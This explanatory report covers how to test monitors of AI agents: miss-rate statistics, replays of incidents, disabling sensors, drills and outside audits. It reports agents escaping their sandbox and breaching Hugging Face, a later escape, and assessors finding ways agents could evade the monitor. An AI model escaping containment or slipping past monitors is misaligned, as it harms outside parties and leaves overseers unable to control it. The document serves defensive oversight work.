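A monitor that misses 3% of such events has a 4.8% chance (0.97 to the hundredth power) of catching all 100 in a test, so it would pass about one time in 20. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the miss rate could still be after *n* trials with no misses. The upper limit is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. That is 3% for 100 trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss in 100 trials raises the limit to about 4.7%.

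The trials also have to be independent. If the tester wrote ten kinds of upload and made ten copies of each with different file names, the monitor may treat all the copies of a kind alike. If it does, the test contains only about ten independent trials, and even a perfect result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.

The limit also applies only to events like the planted ones, so more trials of the same upload would not show how often the monitor misses other kinds. If half of real bad events are of other kinds, and the monitor misses 60% of those, it misses at least 30% of bad events overall.

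### Replaying the July breach

Testing a monitor on a recording of a real incident avoids the problem of invented misconduct. For an account published on 29 October, OpenAI tested its current monitors on the recorded behaviour of the agents from the July incident. Business Today reports that in the test the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the real incident. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it believes this would have given responders time to interrupt the agents.

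These figures are hard to reconcile with the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, in which the agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first obtained Hugging Face's internal data more than 76 hours later. OpenAI may be dating the breach from an earlier moment, since Hugging Face's reconstruction of the agents' actions begins on 9 July.

The warning is early on either count, but the replay tests the monitors on a case that OpenAI had already used to improve them. A fairer test would use incidents that the people tuning the monitors have never seen. Few companies will have many such incidents, and catching three out of three would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence.

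The replay also leaves out the main failure of July, which was that the monitors weren't running on the evaluation. It assumes full coverage and tests only whether the monitors recognise the behaviour. It also can't show what responders would have done. If the escape was at 00:06 UTC, the alert would have come at about 5:36 p.m. in San Francisco. Under the paging rules that Diario TI describes, an alert about an evaluation might have waited until the next morning. Even by OpenAI's own count, more than 14 hours would still have been left at 9 a.m., but someone would have had to decide to stop the run. Diario TI adds that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and has published no independent validation.

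Recorded agents also can't try anything new. OpenAI compares models with a method that avoids this limit. It removes identifying details from a real conversation and has a model continue from a chosen point. A second language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and the calls from the original session. A company could test a monitor the same way, and the agent might then do something nobody had tuned the monitor to catch. However, an inconsistency in the imitated responses can reveal that the environment is artificial, which is also the problem with planted events.

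### The September escape

In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. This incident is better evidence than the replay because nobody could have tuned the monitors to it beforehand. The Tribune reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

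This is still one case, and by the formula above, one success in one trial allows a miss rate of up to 95%. Even that bound is valid only if the trial was unbiased, and OpenAI could report the escape only because somebody or something noticed it. If the monitors missed another escape that month, it may not have been counted.

The three minutes may also be unusually short, because the escape happened in training, and frontier training is the only work whose alerts can wake staff at night. The 18 minutes run only until a person started reading, so they exclude the time it took to understand the alert and stop the model.

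### Switching off a sensor

A tester should also sometimes switch off a sensor and time how long it takes anyone to notice. For example, an engineer could stop the kernel sensor on one test machine without telling the colleague on duty. If the sensor normally sends a heartbeat every minute, an alarm should go off within a few minutes.

Partial failures are harder to notice. The engineer can leave the sensor running but make it send empty records, or make it send its records to an address that nobody reads. The sensor's heartbeat might continue in both cases. The company could then learn that it detects a stopped sensor in three minutes but takes three weeks to detect one that is running without delivering useful records. The test creates a blind spot while it lasts, so the engineer should run it on a machine doing harmless work, and somebody has to be ready to turn the sensor back on.

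guardscope also requires a health report from its kernel sensor. It confirms that a control really stopped an action by checking that the kernel sensor saw no trace of it. If the sensor were dead, there would be no trace of anything, and every refusal would appear to have worked. When a run has no kernel sensor, guardscope labels the results self-reported and unverified.

To test survival, the engineer disables a constraint instead. She gives her script administrator rights over a copy of the harness and repeats the 100 uploads. In the invented results above, the number flagged falls from 81 to 45. This drop suggests that the monitor depends on something in the harness that the script can now change. The result also gives the joint failure rate that matters for independence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as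 "defense in depth". A survival test checks whether the monitoring still works when one of the other layers has failed. The copy of the harness has to match the real one closely, including its stored passwords and logins. If the copy has separate passwords, the test can't reveal that the real harness and monitor share one.

### Response drills

In a drill, the company sends its responders a realistic alert and times their response. At 5 a.m. on a Sunday, for example, it could send them evidence of a port sweep during a hacking test, then record when someone acknowledges the alert, decides what to do and stops the run. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Drills can reveal such failures before a real incident.

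The drill should also test whether information reaches the people who need it. In July, OpenAI's leaders didn't know what two other groups of staff had learned about the agents' message board. A company could give half the evidence to the engineer on duty and the other half to a research team, then see whether anyone puts the two together.

Staff who know that a drill is coming will answer faster than usual, but if surprise drills are frequent, responders may mistake a real alert for another exercise. A company may also refuse to interrupt an expensive training run for practice, which leaves the most important step untested unless it uses a cheaper workload instead. Drills also provide few data points. A company that holds one a month and passes every one for a year could still have a failure rate as high as 22%.

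### Outside assessment

Outside assessors have less reason than the company to overlook a weakness, and they may try things that its own staff haven't thought of. But the company usually decides what they can examine. OpenAI limited METR's August investigation of the breach to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the warning in late May and the alert on 19 July that led to the shutdown. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models.

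In an October assessment, METR and Redwood Research estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models and 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. They also found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI now says it has fixed most of them, but the assessors have not verified this. Constantin (2026), in *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI’s agents could slip past its monitor*, and Diario TI reported both the assessment and OpenAI's response.

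Test results also go out of date. OpenAI acknowledges that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A new agent model may write less about its plans, a new reviewer model may miss different things, and a change to the harness may open a route that no sensor covers. A company should repeat its planted events after each change and hide some of them from the people who tune the monitor.
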